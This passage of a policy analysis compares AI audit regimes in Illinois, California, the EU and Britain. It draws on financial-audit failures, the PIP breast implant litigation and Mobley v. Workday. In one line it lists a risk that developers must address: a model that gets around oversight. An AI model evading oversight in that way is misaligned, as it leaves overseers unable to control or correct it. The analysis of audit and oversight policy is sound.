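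A has broken its framework. Its auditor would have to decide whether the breach was material, and the state could fine A up to $1 million. B can say that the filter was an appropriate precaution, and its auditor would have little basis for disagreeing. B would get the better report even though its model is probably more dangerous than A's.

The law limits this problem by prescribing ten topics that every framework must cover:

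- how the developer uses national, international and industry standards
- how it defines and assesses thresholds for dangerous capabilities
- how it applies safeguards when a model may be dangerous
- how it reviews the tests and safeguards before it releases a model or uses it extensively inside the company
- how it uses outside assessors
- when it updates the framework
- how it protects unreleased models from theft or tampering
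- how it identifies and responds to serious incidents
- how its management makes sure that staff follow the framework
- how it handles risks from its own internal use of models, including a model that gets around oversight

B's one-sentence promise would fail this test because it does not explain how B decides that a capability is "significant". B could address this gap by adding that a panel of its own scientists decides case by case. The law requires a framework to describe how the developer "approaches" each topic but sets no thresholds itself. An auditor can therefore fail a framework that omits a topic much more easily than one that covers it weakly.

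A could also avoid its difficulty next year by raising its limit from 20 questions to 25. It would have to publish the new framework within 30 days and justify the change, but would not need anyone's approval. Publication lets journalists and rival companies object, and a developer might find it embarrassing to explain why its new model needed a higher limit, but the law still gives a cautious company a reason to promise less.

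Regardless of what it has promised, a developer must not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. If B told the public that its model had no useful knowledge about viruses, despite knowing that the model had answered 60 questions, B would break the law however vague its framework was.

There are reasonable arguments for letting developers write their own frameworks. Legislators do not know how many of the 100 questions is too many, and a figure they chose in 2026 might make no sense for a model built in 2028. Developers know the most about their own tests. The law also requires companies to keep the specific promises they make, which gives those promises more force than voluntary pledges. These arguments support the law as a way to make companies keep their promises, but a clean audit report would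 not show whether those promises were adequate.

### What the auditor sees and what the public gets

The Illinois law requires the auditor to be competent and to have experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee must not depend on the result. Unlike the EU's Digital Services Act, the Illinois law does not expressly stop auditors from selling other services to the same client, and it does not limit how many years an auditor can keep a client.

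Developers must give the auditor "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything they publish under the law. But they may restrict how the auditor handles secrets, for example by requiring the auditor to read documents on the company's premises and forbidding copying or note-taking. A ban on notes would be strange in financial auditing, where auditors are expected to keep a record of the evidence behind their opinion.

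The law does not mention testing the model or interviewing staff. An auditor could argue that both are "reasonably necessary", but the developer might disagree, and the law does not specify who would decide. A firm could probably meet its obligations with a process audit.

The auditor's report must state whether the developer has "substantially complied", describe any material deviations, and assess the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff in charge of safety have real authority. It must also list the auditor's methods, the information reviewed, and any conflicts of interest among the auditor's staff, and the lead auditor signs it. New York's bias audits include no comparable assessment of management.

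Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The developer makes the redactions itself and may remove whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why. The state's emergency management agency and Attorney General also receive the redacted copy, and if they ask for access to the report, the developer may still redact it. The law gives these officials no clear right to demand a full copy, though the legislature seems to have expected them to hold one sometimes, because the law exempts unredacted reports in their possession from public records requests.

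The Illinois law does not penalize a developer for a bad audit report itself. The Attorney General can sue a large developer for breaking its framework, skipping the audit, making misleading statements or failing to publish a required document, but private citizens cannot sue. The maximum penalty is $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a company with revenue of $500 million, the smallest the law covers, the fine for a first violation would be at most 0.2% of a year's revenue, while the European Commission can fine a platform up to 6%. The fines are trivial for the largest developers, so the main pressure will have to come from customers, investors and the press.

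Illinois lets a developer follow a federal law instead of the state's own if the state's emergency management agency designates it as a substitute. The federal law must require independent audits at least substantially equivalent to those Illinois requires. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) surveys federal bills, executive actions and industry plans as well as state laws.

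### California's voluntary system

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on 9 September 2026. SB 813 creates an official status for auditors, the "independent verification organisation". The state's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to decide how auditors can apply for the status and how they can lose it. The Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, calls the framework voluntary, and the text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) states that no developer has to hire one of these organisations or undergo an audit.

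An organisation applying to become a designated auditor must tell the agency which benchmarks, metrics and methods it proposes to use. The auditor therefore proposes the standards, which is better than letting the developer propose them. But a developer can still hire whichever designated auditor has the metrics that best suit its model. Each auditor must send the agency and the legislature a yearly summary of its standards and methods, which would at least let outsiders see how auditors differ.

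The agency must also convene working groups, including engineers from competing AI companies and experts in AI safety, to help identify suitable standards. It must consult consumer, labour and civil society groups only "as appropriate". An earlier draft gave such groups a stronger position. According to the California Assembly's analysis of that draft, a new state commission would have written two sets of standards, one for minimum legal compliance and one for developers that wanted to show they went well beyond it. The draft, preserved in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), would have given one of the commission's seven seats to civil society, one to workers' interests and one to the Attorney General.

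The final law removed the commission, a public body with seats for different interests that would have had some authority to choose among those interests. Engineers from the companies that will face the audits have less of that authority, which matters to anyone who disagrees with the standards. The working groups might still produce better technical standards than a commission would have, since the engineers know how the models work.

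### Whether an audit protects a developer in court

SB 813 was originally much more attractive to developers. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) names Fathom, a non-profit that promotes independent verification, as the source of the bill. The spring 2025 version would have let private bodies certify AI models as having acceptable risks. It would also have given certified developers what the law firm Pillsbury called at the time "a powerful affirmative defense".

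If an AI system gave a factory faulty instructions that led to a worker being hurt, and the worker sued the developer, the first version of the plan would have let the developer defeat the claim by showing that the model had a certificate when the accident happened. A later draft in 2025 weakened this to a rebuttable presumption, under which the court would have assumed that a certified developer had taken reasonable care unless the worker proved otherwise. By January 2026 the presumption had also been removed.

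Under the law as passed, an audit carried out under an identified standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" such a case. The developer can show the court a favourable audit as evidence of care. The worker's lawyers can point out what the auditor failed to check, and can presumably use an unfavourable audit as well. The law also says that failing to meet a standard does not by itself make a developer liable.

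The first version of SB 813 would have given developers legal protection based on an auditor's opinion, even if the auditor had used lenient metrics. Dropping that protection was sensible because nobody yet knows how well these audits work, but it also removed the best reason for developers to volunteer. A company that commissions an audit under the bill pays for it, reveals its secrets to outsiders and creates a document that could help someone sue it. In exchange, it gets some helpful evidence and perhaps a better reputation. Few developers would find that worthwhile unless buyers or insurers demanded audits.

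### Registering auditors

AB 1405 places obligations on auditors rather than developers. From 1 January 2029, nobody may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" in California without registering. The text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) defines this as an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems that an AI system needs to comply with state law. California already requires large frontier developers to publish and follow safety frameworks, so an audit of whether a developer has done this would seem to be covered.

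Registered auditors must describe their procedures and name the standards they use. They may not audit their own work or assign anyone to an audit who held a relevant job at the auditee in the previous 12 months. An earlier draft also prohibited auditors from taking a job with the auditee for 12 months after the audit. The final law only prohibits people from seeking or accepting such a job while they are working on the audit, so an auditor who hopes to join the company later may be reluctant to displease it.

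Auditors must also report the limits of their work, including anything within its scope that they did not assess and any gaps in the evidence they received. This requirement would have exposed many of the weaknesses in New York's bias audits. But the auditor gives the report to the auditee, and AB 1405 does not require anyone to publish it.

Registration does not test an auditor's competence, and the agency will publish a notice that listing an auditor is not an endorsement. The public can report misconduct through the registry, and the agency can investigate and remove an auditor, but the law does not require it to re-examine a sample of audits. Licensed accountants can satisfy the rules on independence and reporting largely by following their own professional standards, and complaints against them go to the state's accountancy board. Accountancy is the only profession here with long experience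 of disciplining auditors, but its rules were not written for judging whether a model can help build a weapon.

Virginia is at an earlier stage. Its HB 797 directs a legislative commission on technology and science to study the licensing of AI auditors and recommend a law. In *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, the campaign group Transparency Coalition expects legislators to consider a licensing bill in early 2027. The group gave input on the Illinois bill and testified for the California ones, so it is describing policies it helped promote.

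### How deep a frontier audit could go

Brundage and colleagues recommend a different use for each of their four levels of assurance. They work at about two dozen organisations, several of which assess or insure AI systems and could gain business from mandatory audits.

| Level | What the auditor relies on and examines | What Brundage and colleagues recommend |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Relies heavily on information from the company and mainly assesses particular systems | Starting point for all frontier AI |
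| 2 | Has more access to non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and looks at risks across the company | Near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| 3 | Takes fewer assumptions for granted and examines the full range of relevant systems and procedures | Research and pilots, as it is not yet feasible |
| 4 | Can rule out any deception by the company that would matter to the result | Research and later pilots, as it is not yet feasible |

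Under the proposal, auditors providing a higher level of assurance should see more of the model's internal workings, the training process, computing use and records of management decisions, and should be freer to interview staff. To protect secrets, a developer could show the most sensitive material to only a few members of the audit team at the developer's premises, or use AI to summarise documents it cannot share.

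An Illinois audit would resemble level 2 in one respect, because the auditor must examine the developer's internal controls as well as its products. Whether the audit is as deep as level 2 will depend on how auditors and developers interpret "reasonably necessary" materials. If developers interpret the phrase narrowly, the auditor will rely on what the developer says about its own tests, as at level 1.

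Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to define their own metrics and criteria instead of only confirming the company's. This would partly solve the problem of Developer B, because its auditor could then say that 60 correct answers is too many. The auditor would still need a reason that B and the public could accept. In Illinois, the auditor may recommend better policies and processes for complying with the law, but it rules only on whether the developer complied.

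Yearly audits may also be too infrequent. Brundage and colleagues warn that a finding can become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep changing their models and the software around them. They propose that each finding should come with the conditions under which it holds and expire when those conditions change. A new model or a serious incident would trigger another review, and automated monitoring would cover whatever changes fastest. Illinois requires a developer to publish a summary of its risk assessments when it releases a new model, but no auditor has to check the summary beforehand. The model could therefore be in use for months before an independent report on it appears.

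### What financial audits can and cannot catch

Supporters of the new laws often compare AI auditors to accountants. The Transparency Coalition argues that accounting firms stake their reputation on each company whose books they approve, and that one fraud can destroy a firm. Its example is Arthur Andersen, which approved the accounts of the energy company Enron. Enron had hidden huge debts and went bankrupt in 2001. Andersen collapsed the following year, after prosecutors charged it with obstructing justice by destroying Enron documents.

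Enron is an awkward example for the argument that reputation keeps auditors honest, because Andersen had the same reputation to lose before the scandal but still did not report the fraud. It also earned more from Enron for consulting and other services than for the audit. The US Congress did not think reputation was enough, and in 2002 it restricted the other services that auditors could sell to the companies they audited and created a public board to inspect the auditors of listed companies.

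An audit firm can survive a fraud at a company it audits. Wirecard, a German payments company, admitted in June 2020 that €1.9 billion in its accounts probably did not exist. EY had approved the company's accounts for about a decade. Germany's audit regulator later fined EY and temporarily barred it from taking on new audits of major companies in Germany, but EY remains one of the largest accounting firms in the world.

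Ordinary financial audits are poor at catching fraud because auditors depend on evidence from the company they are auditing. They check a sample of records, which people who want to deceive them can forge. Wirecard's missing money was supposedly held in bank accounts in Asia, and for several years the auditors accepted documents from third parties as proof. Journalists at the *Financial Times*, helped by a whistleblower, had questioned the company's accounts long before it collapsed.

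An AI auditor that reads a developer's test results is in a similar position. If staff ran the virus test ten times and filed only the lowest score, the documents would look in order. To detect this, the auditor would need to run the test itself or check the computer logs of how often staff ran it. Only an audit at the fourth level could rule out such deception, and nobody can carry one out yet. The Illinois audits will be better at finding carelessness, such as a missed review or a safety officer without authority.

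Besides requiring audits, the Illinois law protects employees who work on serious safety incidents if they report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law to the state. Large developers must also let these employees report problems anonymously inside the company, and must send them monthly updates on the investigation. Given how the Wirecard fraud came to light, these protections may do more to expose a dishonest developer than the audit.

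Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the public board that Congress created after the Enron scandal. It could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. Illinois has not created such a body. California's agency will be able to remove auditors, but it will not have the board's standards or its duty to inspect auditors' work.

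### Whether there is a profession to do the work

The Illinois law assumes that qualified auditors exist and requires them to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", a phrase borrowed from accountancy, which has extensive written standards. No comparable standards exist for auditing the safety of frontier models. California's legislators seem to have noticed this gap, since AB 1405 requires industry standards only "to the extent appropriate standards are available".

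*Going pro* (2025), the Ada Lovelace Institute's study of whether to professionalise AI assurance, described the field as fragmented and its efforts as largely ad hoc. According to Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI*, many assessors are small organisations that could easily become dependent on the AI companies they assess. Few companies are large enough to fall under the Illinois law, so an auditor that loses one client may struggle to find another. Europe's platform auditors also have few potential clients, but these auditors are mostly giant accounting firms that could survive losing one.

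The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, accepts that outside assessment can reduce conflicts of interest and bring in more kinds of expertise, but it calls effective assessment an open technical and policy problem. Even a well-trained auditor with full access would still find it hard to build a test that measures what it is meant to measure, or to predict how people will use or misuse a system. Experts also disagree about which risks matter most and how they might arise.

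Supporters can reply that professions usually follow demand, as accountancy did in Britain. Few people would train to audit frontier developers if no one had to hire them. The small number of developers also helps in one way, because a few good audit teams could cover them all. Brundage and colleagues suggest that firms without all the skills needed could subcontract or work together, so an accounting firm might examine the management while a technical laboratory tested the models. They also point out that companies already show sensitive information to financial auditors, potential buyers and the specialists they pay to attack their computer systems.

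This is a fair answer to the claim that audits are impossible, but it does not show that the early ones will be reliable. British accountancy took decades to develop its standards, and investors lost money in the meantime. In Illinois, the audit duty starts about 18 months after the governor signed the law. California's agency may take just as long to publish its criteria for expert auditors, and the state's registry may not open until a year after that. The first firms to audit frontier developers will therefore probably have to set many of the standards themselves.

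## Breast implants, the EU AI Act and who answers for a failed audit

Advocates of auditing promise that audits will make clear who is responsible when something goes wrong. A long European dispute over breast implants is a good test of this promise, because the EU AI Act relies on the same kind of auditor. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled implants with a cheap silicone gel that it had never submitted for approval, while the German firm TÜV Rheinland certified PIP's quality system. Thousands of women have since sued TÜV Rheinland for compensation.

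### What TÜV Rheinland inspected

PIP chose TÜV Rheinland as its notified body, a private organisation authorised under EU law to assess products before sale. Under the EU's 1993 directive on medical devices, the notified body had to audit the manufacturer's quality system, examine the design file for the implants and return periodically to check that the company still followed its procedures. TÜV Rheinland's certificates allowed PIP to put the CE mark on the implants and sell them anywhere in the EU.

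The design file named an approved gel from the supplier NuSil. French criminal investigators established that, from October 2002, PIP had used a different gel. The French health products agency discovered this during an inspection in March 2010, after an abnormal number of implants had ruptured. According to Le Quotidien du Médecin, a French medical newspaper, PIP had by then sold almost a million faulty implants, and an estimated 400,000 women were affected, most of them in Latin America. More than half of the 30,000 women with PIP implants in France had them removed.

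TÜV Rheinland largely audited PIP's processes. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 16 February 2017* (2017) records eight visits to PIP between 1998 and 2008, all announced. On the facts before that court, TÜV never inspected PIP's business records or had the implants examined. Le Quotidien du Médecin counts 13 checks over a slightly longer period, none of which found a breach. French courts later established that the auditors had looked at the purchasing department's work from November 2004.

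### The duty to be alert

Elisabeth Schmitt received PIP implants in Germany in 2008 and had them removed in 2012. She sued TÜV for €40,000, arguing that reading PIP's invoices and delivery notes would have revealed the fraud. Germany's Federal Court of Justice asked the EU court what the directive required of a notified body.

The EU court ruled in 2017 that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine devices or read business records. But it had to act "with all due diligence". If there was evidence that a device might break the rules, the notified body had to take all necessary steps to find out whether the certificate should stand. The court also held that notified bodies exist partly to protect patients. Verbruggen and van Leeuwen explain in *The Liability of Notified Bodies under the EU's New Approach* that this did not give patients a right to damages under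 EU law. Each country's law decides whether a careless notified body has to pay.

Under the ruling, an auditor must investigate when it has evidence, but it will often get that evidence only by investigating. Verbruggen and van Leeuwen doubt that TÜV could have discovered the fraud through announced visits alone, and they point out that certification is not designed to catch fraud. It depends largely on companies being willing to follow the rules.

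### Two countries, two answers

The courts gave different answers for ten years.

| Year | Court | Ruling on TÜV |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Toulon commercial court | Liable, and must make provisional payments |
| 2015 | Aix-en-Provence appeal court | Not at fault |
| 2017 | German Federal Court of Justice | Not liable to Schmitt |
| 2018 | French Court of Cassation | Overturned the 2015 ruling |
| 2020 | German Federal Court of Justice | Not liable under contract, but liability outside contract is possible |
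| 2021 | Aix-en-Provence and Paris appeal courts | At fault |
| 2023 | French Court of Cassation | Fault confirmed, but parts of the damages cases reopened |

Schmitt lost because, on the facts she had presented, the German court could not find that TÜV knew or should have known about the fraud before her operation. Three years later, the same court ruled in Bundesgerichtshof's *Urteil VII ZR 151/18* (2020) that patients could not rely on TÜV's contract with PIP. MedTech Europe's *Judgement of the German Federal Court on the liability Notified Bodies* (2020) reports that the court left open the possibility of claims outside contract law.

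The French courts had the results of a criminal investigation. The Cour de cassation's *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023) sets out the decisive evidence. PIP's purchases of the approved NuSil gel fell sharply from 2002, and in 2004 it bought none. That year it made about 20,000 implants of the type supposed to contain NuSil gel, as many as in the previous three years combined. At an assumed 300 grams each, they would have needed six tonnes of it. PIP had deleted its purchases of the unapproved gel from its purchasing database, but had not added fake purchases of NuSil gel. The auditors had checked the purchasing department, and some of them told investigators that checking the supply of raw materials was one of the first steps in this kind of audit.

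The court accepted that this mismatch was an obvious warning that should have led to an unannounced visit. Such a visit would have exposed the fraud, because PIP's employees hid the unapproved gel only when they knew an audit was coming. Asking NuSil how much gel it had delivered would also have exposed it.

TÜV replied that PIP bought many materials for many products, so the auditors would have had to isolate one gel, work out how much each implant needed and allow for old stock. It argued that nobody does this without a reason for suspicion, and that the implants' rupture rate had been about average until late 2009. In its statement *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023), TÜV Rheinland says that its role was to verify procedures, not to test products. This reasonably explains why an ordinary sample of documents might miss a gradual fall in purchases,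 but it is much less persuasive for a year in which PIP bought no approved gel.

A second French ruling from the same day, the Cour de cassation's *Pourvoi n° 22-11.541* (2023), criticises the auditors' judgement as well as their arithmetic. Auditors from TÜV's French subsidiary had found significant and recurring departures from the approved quality system, including in sterilisation and complaint handling. They played down these findings, recommended that PIP keep its certificate and grew steadily closer to the client.

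### Who paid

PIP went into liquidation in March 2010. Its founder, Jean-Claude Mas, received a four-year prison sentence and a €75,000 fine, and died in 2019. The women therefore had to seek compensation from someone else who could pay it.

After the 2013 judgment, TÜV paid €5.8 million to about 1,700 women, or roughly €3,400 each, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Prothèses mammaires PIP* (2015). When TÜV won its appeal two years later, the women faced having to repay the money, until France's highest court overturned that ruling (Medical Xpress, *Top French court nixes ruling on faulty breast implants*, 2018). An appeal court also forced PIP's insurer to open a compensation scheme in 2015. But the policy covered only harm in French territory, and most of the affected women lived elsewhere. The EU court ruled in 2020 that this territorial limit was not unlawful discrimination (Neumann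 summarises the case in *Der Fall „TÜV Rheinland, Allianz“*).

The sums rose once courts began to assess women individually. In Reuters' *Court orders Germany's TUV to pay compensation to faulty breast implant victims* (2023), lawyers for 13 women reported awards against TÜV of between €7,000 and more than €37,000 each, averaging €16,555. Thousands of other assessments were still under way that May, when the Court of Cassation sent the reopened cases to an appeal court in Lyon. Thirteen years after the fraud came to light, the compensation a woman had received depended heavily on where she had her operation and which lawsuit she had joined.

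### The same scheme in the AI Act

The AI Act uses the same regulatory approach under which PIP's implants were certified. The law sets general requirements, European standards bodies write technical standards for meeting them, and a product that follows those standards is presumed to meet the requirements. The provider, the company that develops an AI system or sells it under its own name, then declares that the system conforms and adds a CE mark. The Act's requirements for "high-risk" systems cover areas such as risk management, data, record-keeping, human oversight and accuracy.

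Most providers will assess their own systems. The table lists the Act's main rules, with starting dates from Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

| Kind of high-risk system | Who assesses it | Rules apply from |
|---|---|---|
| AI for listed uses such as hiring, education, credit and migration | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
| AI for biometric uses, such as identifying people by their faces | The provider, if it fully applies the European standards; otherwise a notified body | 2 December 2027 |
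| AI in products that already have EU safety rules, such as medical devices | Whoever assesses the product under those rules, often a notified body | 2 August 2028 |

When a biometric system meant for police or immigration authorities needs outside assessment, a public regulator does it instead of a notified body. The rules were due to apply to the listed uses on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed this in an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026, The National Law Review reports.

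A provider of hiring software therefore doesn't need an outside auditor. New York requires one for some of the same software, but the audit covers much less.

When a biometric system goes to a notified body, the auditor examines the provider's quality system and technical documents. It can get access to the training and test data, and must run its own tests if it is not satisfied with the provider's. This improves on the rules that applied to PIP. A certificate lasts up to four years for a listed use and five for a regulated product, and a substantial change to the system requires a new assessment. The Act provides for periodic audits but does not mention unannounced ones.

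A certificate attests that the system met the Act's requirements when the notified body assessed it. It does not show how the system treats people at each customer that uses it. It also does not settle which measure of fairness is right, because the Act requires providers to look for bias in their data without specifying a measure.

The provider takes legal responsibility for conformity when it signs the declaration, even if a notified body has approved the system. Authorities can fine providers, the organisations that use the systems, and notified bodies that neglect certain duties. Notified bodies must also carry liability insurance. But the Act does not give an injured person a right to compensation from any of them, and the Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025. Revised EU product liability rules, which apply to products sold after 9 December 2026, let people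 sue the maker of defective software without proving fault. These rules cover injuries and damaged property, so they offer little help to someone unfairly rejected for a job because of a program's output.

Given the AI Act's wording, courts would probably treat notified bodies much as they did in *Schmitt*. The Act aims to protect people's health, safety and rights, but national law determines whether a careless auditor must compensate them, so a patient could again win in France and lose in Germany.

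The EU may undo part of its response to PIP. In 2013 the European Commission recommended that notified bodies visit manufacturers without notice, in a text reproduced by Lexaris, and a 2017 regulation made such visits compulsory for medical devices. The Commission now proposes to abolish most of them, according to *Medizinprodukte*, a July 2026 statement by TÜV-Verband, a trade association of German testing companies. Its managing director, Joachim Bühler, warned that many defects would be found only after somebody became suspicious or was hurt. The association's members earn money from these visits, but PIP's employees hid the gel only when they knew inspectors were coming. On 3 December 2026, when the European Parliament's health committee voted on the reform, TÜV-Verband also objected to exempting medical devices from parts of the AI Act.

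### Mobley v. Workday

An American lawsuit shows how responsibility can be divided when no certifier is involved. Workday sells software that many employers use to process job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the company in February 2023, claiming that its screening tools discriminated by race, age and disability.

The jobs Mobley sought were with Workday's customers, so Workday itself had not refused to hire him. Federal discrimination law covers employers, employment agencies and employers' agents. The court in California rejected the argument that Workday was an employment agency, because nothing showed that it recruited candidates, but let the claims proceed on the theory that it was an agent. According to Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026), the court found it plausible that employers had handed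 Workday their traditional job of rejecting some candidates and advancing others. The court also wanted to avoid a loophole, as the law firm Seyfarth notes in *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026). If only employers could be liable, a vendor whose software screened people for thousands of companies might never have to defend it.

In May 2025 the court provisionally allowed a nationwide group action for applicants aged 40 or over. Mobley had met what Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) calls a "low bar". Other applicants had until 7 March 2026 to join, according to the radio station KCCR. In January 2026 Workday argued that the federal age discrimination law does not let job applicants sue over practices that merely have a worse effect on older people. Two federal appeals courts have taken that view, according to HR Dive. The case continued,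 and in June the judge, Rita Lin, also allowed claims under California law. These include claims by people who lived and applied for jobs elsewhere, because the alleged discrimination took place at Workday's Californian headquarters (People of Color in Tech's *California Judge Allows Discrimination Claims To Proceed In Lawsuit* (2026)). None of these rulings decides whether the software discriminated.

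Bias testing is evidence in such a case but not a complete defence. Under federal rules on age discrimination, an employer's efforts to measure the effect on older workers are relevant to whether it acted reasonably. Under California's rules, in force since October 2025, the quality and results of bias tests are relevant, as is what the company did about the results. A company that tested its software, found a gap and ignored it could be worse off in court than if it had found no gap. A New York bias audit would not help much against Mobley's age claim, because it compares results only by sex and race.

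The same test can also be more useful to the vendor than to the employer. Suppose a vendor's audit, covering all its customers, finds that the software recommends 30% of applicants under 40 and 27% of older ones, an impact ratio of 0.9. One customer sets the software to favour recent graduates, and for that customer it recommends 30% of the younger applicants and 12% of the older ones, a ratio of 0.4. The vendor's audit is accurate, but that customer cannot use it to justify its own results. The vendor may still have to explain why it offered the setting.

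### Who did it, who must explain and who pays

Being responsible for a harm can mean having caused it, having to explain it, or having to pay for it. An audit helps with some of these more than others.

Audits do not reliably identify who caused the harm, especially if the culprit is concealing their role. PIP's managers committed the fraud, and neither eight visits nor 13 revealed it. In the hiring example, an impact ratio of 0.4 does not show whether the model, the customer's settings or a recruiter's habits produced the gap. An auditor could find out by running the same applications with the setting on and off, but few bias audits do this.

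Audits are most useful for working out who owes an explanation, because they leave a record. TÜV's auditors had signed reports and described their procedures to investigators, so the court could compare what they did with what they should have noticed. Without that record, TÜV could more easily have said that the figures were not its responsibility. But the explanation came in court, years after the operations, and auditors normally owe confidentiality to their clients. The AI Act gives people affected by certain high-risk decisions a right to an explanation from the organisation using the system, not from the auditor.

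Courts decide who pays according to national law, the insurance policy and the solvency of the parties, and the audit report is only one piece of evidence. Criminal courts found that PIP had defrauded TÜV, while civil courts found that TÜV had been careless, and these findings can both be correct. TÜV's lawyer, Christelle Coslin, complained that PIP was "the great absentee" from the lawsuits and that the women were instead pursuing the firm that had validated its procedures. She was right, and they did so because PIP had no money.

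### Whether liability makes auditors careful

The case for making auditors liable is that the manufacturer chooses and pays the auditor, while the patients, who lose most from a bad audit, have no say. Suppose an unannounced visit costs €10,000, and one manufacturer in 1,000 is hiding a fraud that would do €50 million of harm. If the visit would always find the fraud, it prevents €50,000 of harm on average and is worth making. But an auditor that never has to compensate anyone saves €10,000, and pleases its client, by skipping the visit. If it had to pay even 30% of the harm, skipping the visit would cost it €15,000 on average, so it would have a reason to go.

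The argument against making auditors liable is that they earn a modest fee from each client but could face claims from everyone who used the product. One French lawyer represents about 15,000 of the women. If each received €16,555, the average award in 13 cases, the total would be about €248 million, though 13 cases are a poor basis for predicting the rest. The German appeal court that rejected Schmitt's claim feared that a notified body's liability would be unlimited. Insurers might refuse to cover such a risk, and small firms, which are numerous in the new trade of AI auditing, might be the first to leave the market.

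Liability can also lead auditors to withhold their opinions, as accounting firms may have done under the Digital Services Act. A notified body cannot do this as easily, because it must either issue or refuse a certificate.

Much of the fear should disappear if auditors are liable only for carelessness. In the example, an auditor that made the visit and was still deceived would owe nothing. This works only if auditors know in advance which checks are enough. That can be uncertain, as in the PIP cases, where courts disagreed for a decade about the same company's audits. Even so, the litigation did not drive TÜV Rheinland, the firm with the most to fear, out of certifying medical devices. A cap on damages, compulsory insurance that injured people can claim on directly, and a published list of minimum checks would reduce auditors' risk further, though the cap would leave some victims without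 full compensation if the maker was bankrupt.

Minimum checks will be harder to specify for AI. Everyone agreed that PIP's implants should contain the approved gel, so a court could ask whether a careful auditor would have noticed that they didn't. Suppose an auditor approves a risk score because its predictive values are equal across groups, and a criminal defendant later sues because its false positive rates are not. The court cannot call the auditor careless for failing to compare false positive rates unless the law or the profession already required it.

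## Britain's plan for economic growth through an AI assurance market

The British government has been unusually explicit about the economic benefits it expects from AI audits. In September 2025 a minister told Parliament that a world-leading market in AI assurance, which includes auditing, would "increase trust and confidence in AI, drive economic growth" and attract businesses, according to UK Parliament's *Roadmap to trusted third-party AI assurance* (2025).

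This promise combines two claims. One is that assurance is itself an industry that employs people and can export its services. The other is that audits make people trust AI and therefore use it more. If the law forced companies to buy audits that nobody believed, auditors would prosper but the use of AI would not grow.

### The size of the industry

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) hired the consultancy Frontier Economics to measure the industry. DSIT's *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024) reports 524 firms selling AI assurance in the UK, with about 12,572 employees and £1.01 billion of gross value added (GVA), which is the value of what firms produce minus what they buy from other businesses.

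Few of these firms are independent auditors. Of the 524, 225 are AI developers, 182 are diversified firms, 84 are assurance specialists and 33 are companies that adopted AI and do assurance in-house. The specialists contributed £0.36 billion. Many suppliers sell advice, training or software tools, so the £1.01 billion covers much more than audits. DSIT's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) repeats the figure of 524 in its foreword but gives a count of only 161 "UK-based assurance firms" in its introduction.

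Frontier Economics' *Unlocking the growth potential of the UK's AI assurance market* forecasts that the market's GVA will reach £6.53 billion by 2035. It assumes that the market will keep growing at about the rate of the previous five years, even if many of its problems remain. The forecast implies growth of about 18% a year from 2024. Less than a year after publishing it, DSIT put the 2035 figure at £18.8 billion, which would require growth of about 30% a year.

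The roadmap does not explain how DSIT calculated the higher figure, but attaches a condition to it: "if barriers to widespread AI adoption are addressed". This condition probably accounts for much of the difference between the two figures. The £18.8 billion figure assumes that the government's policy has worked, whereas the £6.53 billion figure assumes that the market carries on as before, so the higher figure is not evidence that the policy will work. It is also larger than the GVA of Britain's entire AI sector, which was £11.8 billion according to the *Artificial Intelligence sector study 2024*.

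The Social Market Foundation, a think tank, gave a similar figure in *Assuring growth* (2024), forecasting that the world market for assurance technology would reach $276 billion by 2030. It estimated that Britain could earn over £18 billion a year if British firms won 8.5% of that market. Each percentage point of market share is worth roughly £2 billion, so the estimate depends heavily on a guess about how well British firms will compete.

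People don't always quote these forecasts with their original conditions. BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI*, from June 2026, gives the £18.8 billion figure and quotes an industry representative who expects the market to grow "six-fold" if barriers are removed, but the six-fold forecast was the one that assumed many barriers would remain.

Even an accurate forecast of the industry's size would not measure its benefit to the economy. If a British AI company pays a British auditor £50,000, the auditor's GVA rises by up to £50,000 and the AI company's falls by £50,000. The country gains only if the audit prevents harm or helps the company sell more. Exports are different because a foreign customer pays for the audit.

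### What Britain had funded by late 2026

The roadmap promised an £11 million AI Assurance Innovation Fund, with a first round of applications in spring 2026. In January 2026 the government announced £10.5 million for a Centre for AI Measurement at the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute (Horton, 2026, *NPL to lead new Centre for AI Measurement*). A notice on the procurement site Find a Tender lists an estimated contract term of four years from April 2026.

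The centre is part of the £11 million fund, according to ITPro's *What the UK's new Centre for AI Measurement means for the future*. If all the centre's money comes from that fund, very little is left for anyone else. In September 2026, the trade association techUK was still planning to discuss what the fund should prioritise "as it opens for applications" (*One year on*, 2026). The centre was asking the public which testing problems it should tackle first (Crick, *Have your say on AI testing and assurance in the UK*, 2026).

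DSIT has also set up a consortium, led by BCS, the professional body for IT. In its first year the consortium is to write a voluntary code of ethics, describe the skills that assurance workers need and list the information they need from clients. All three were under way in September. A professional certificate may follow, probably for auditors first.

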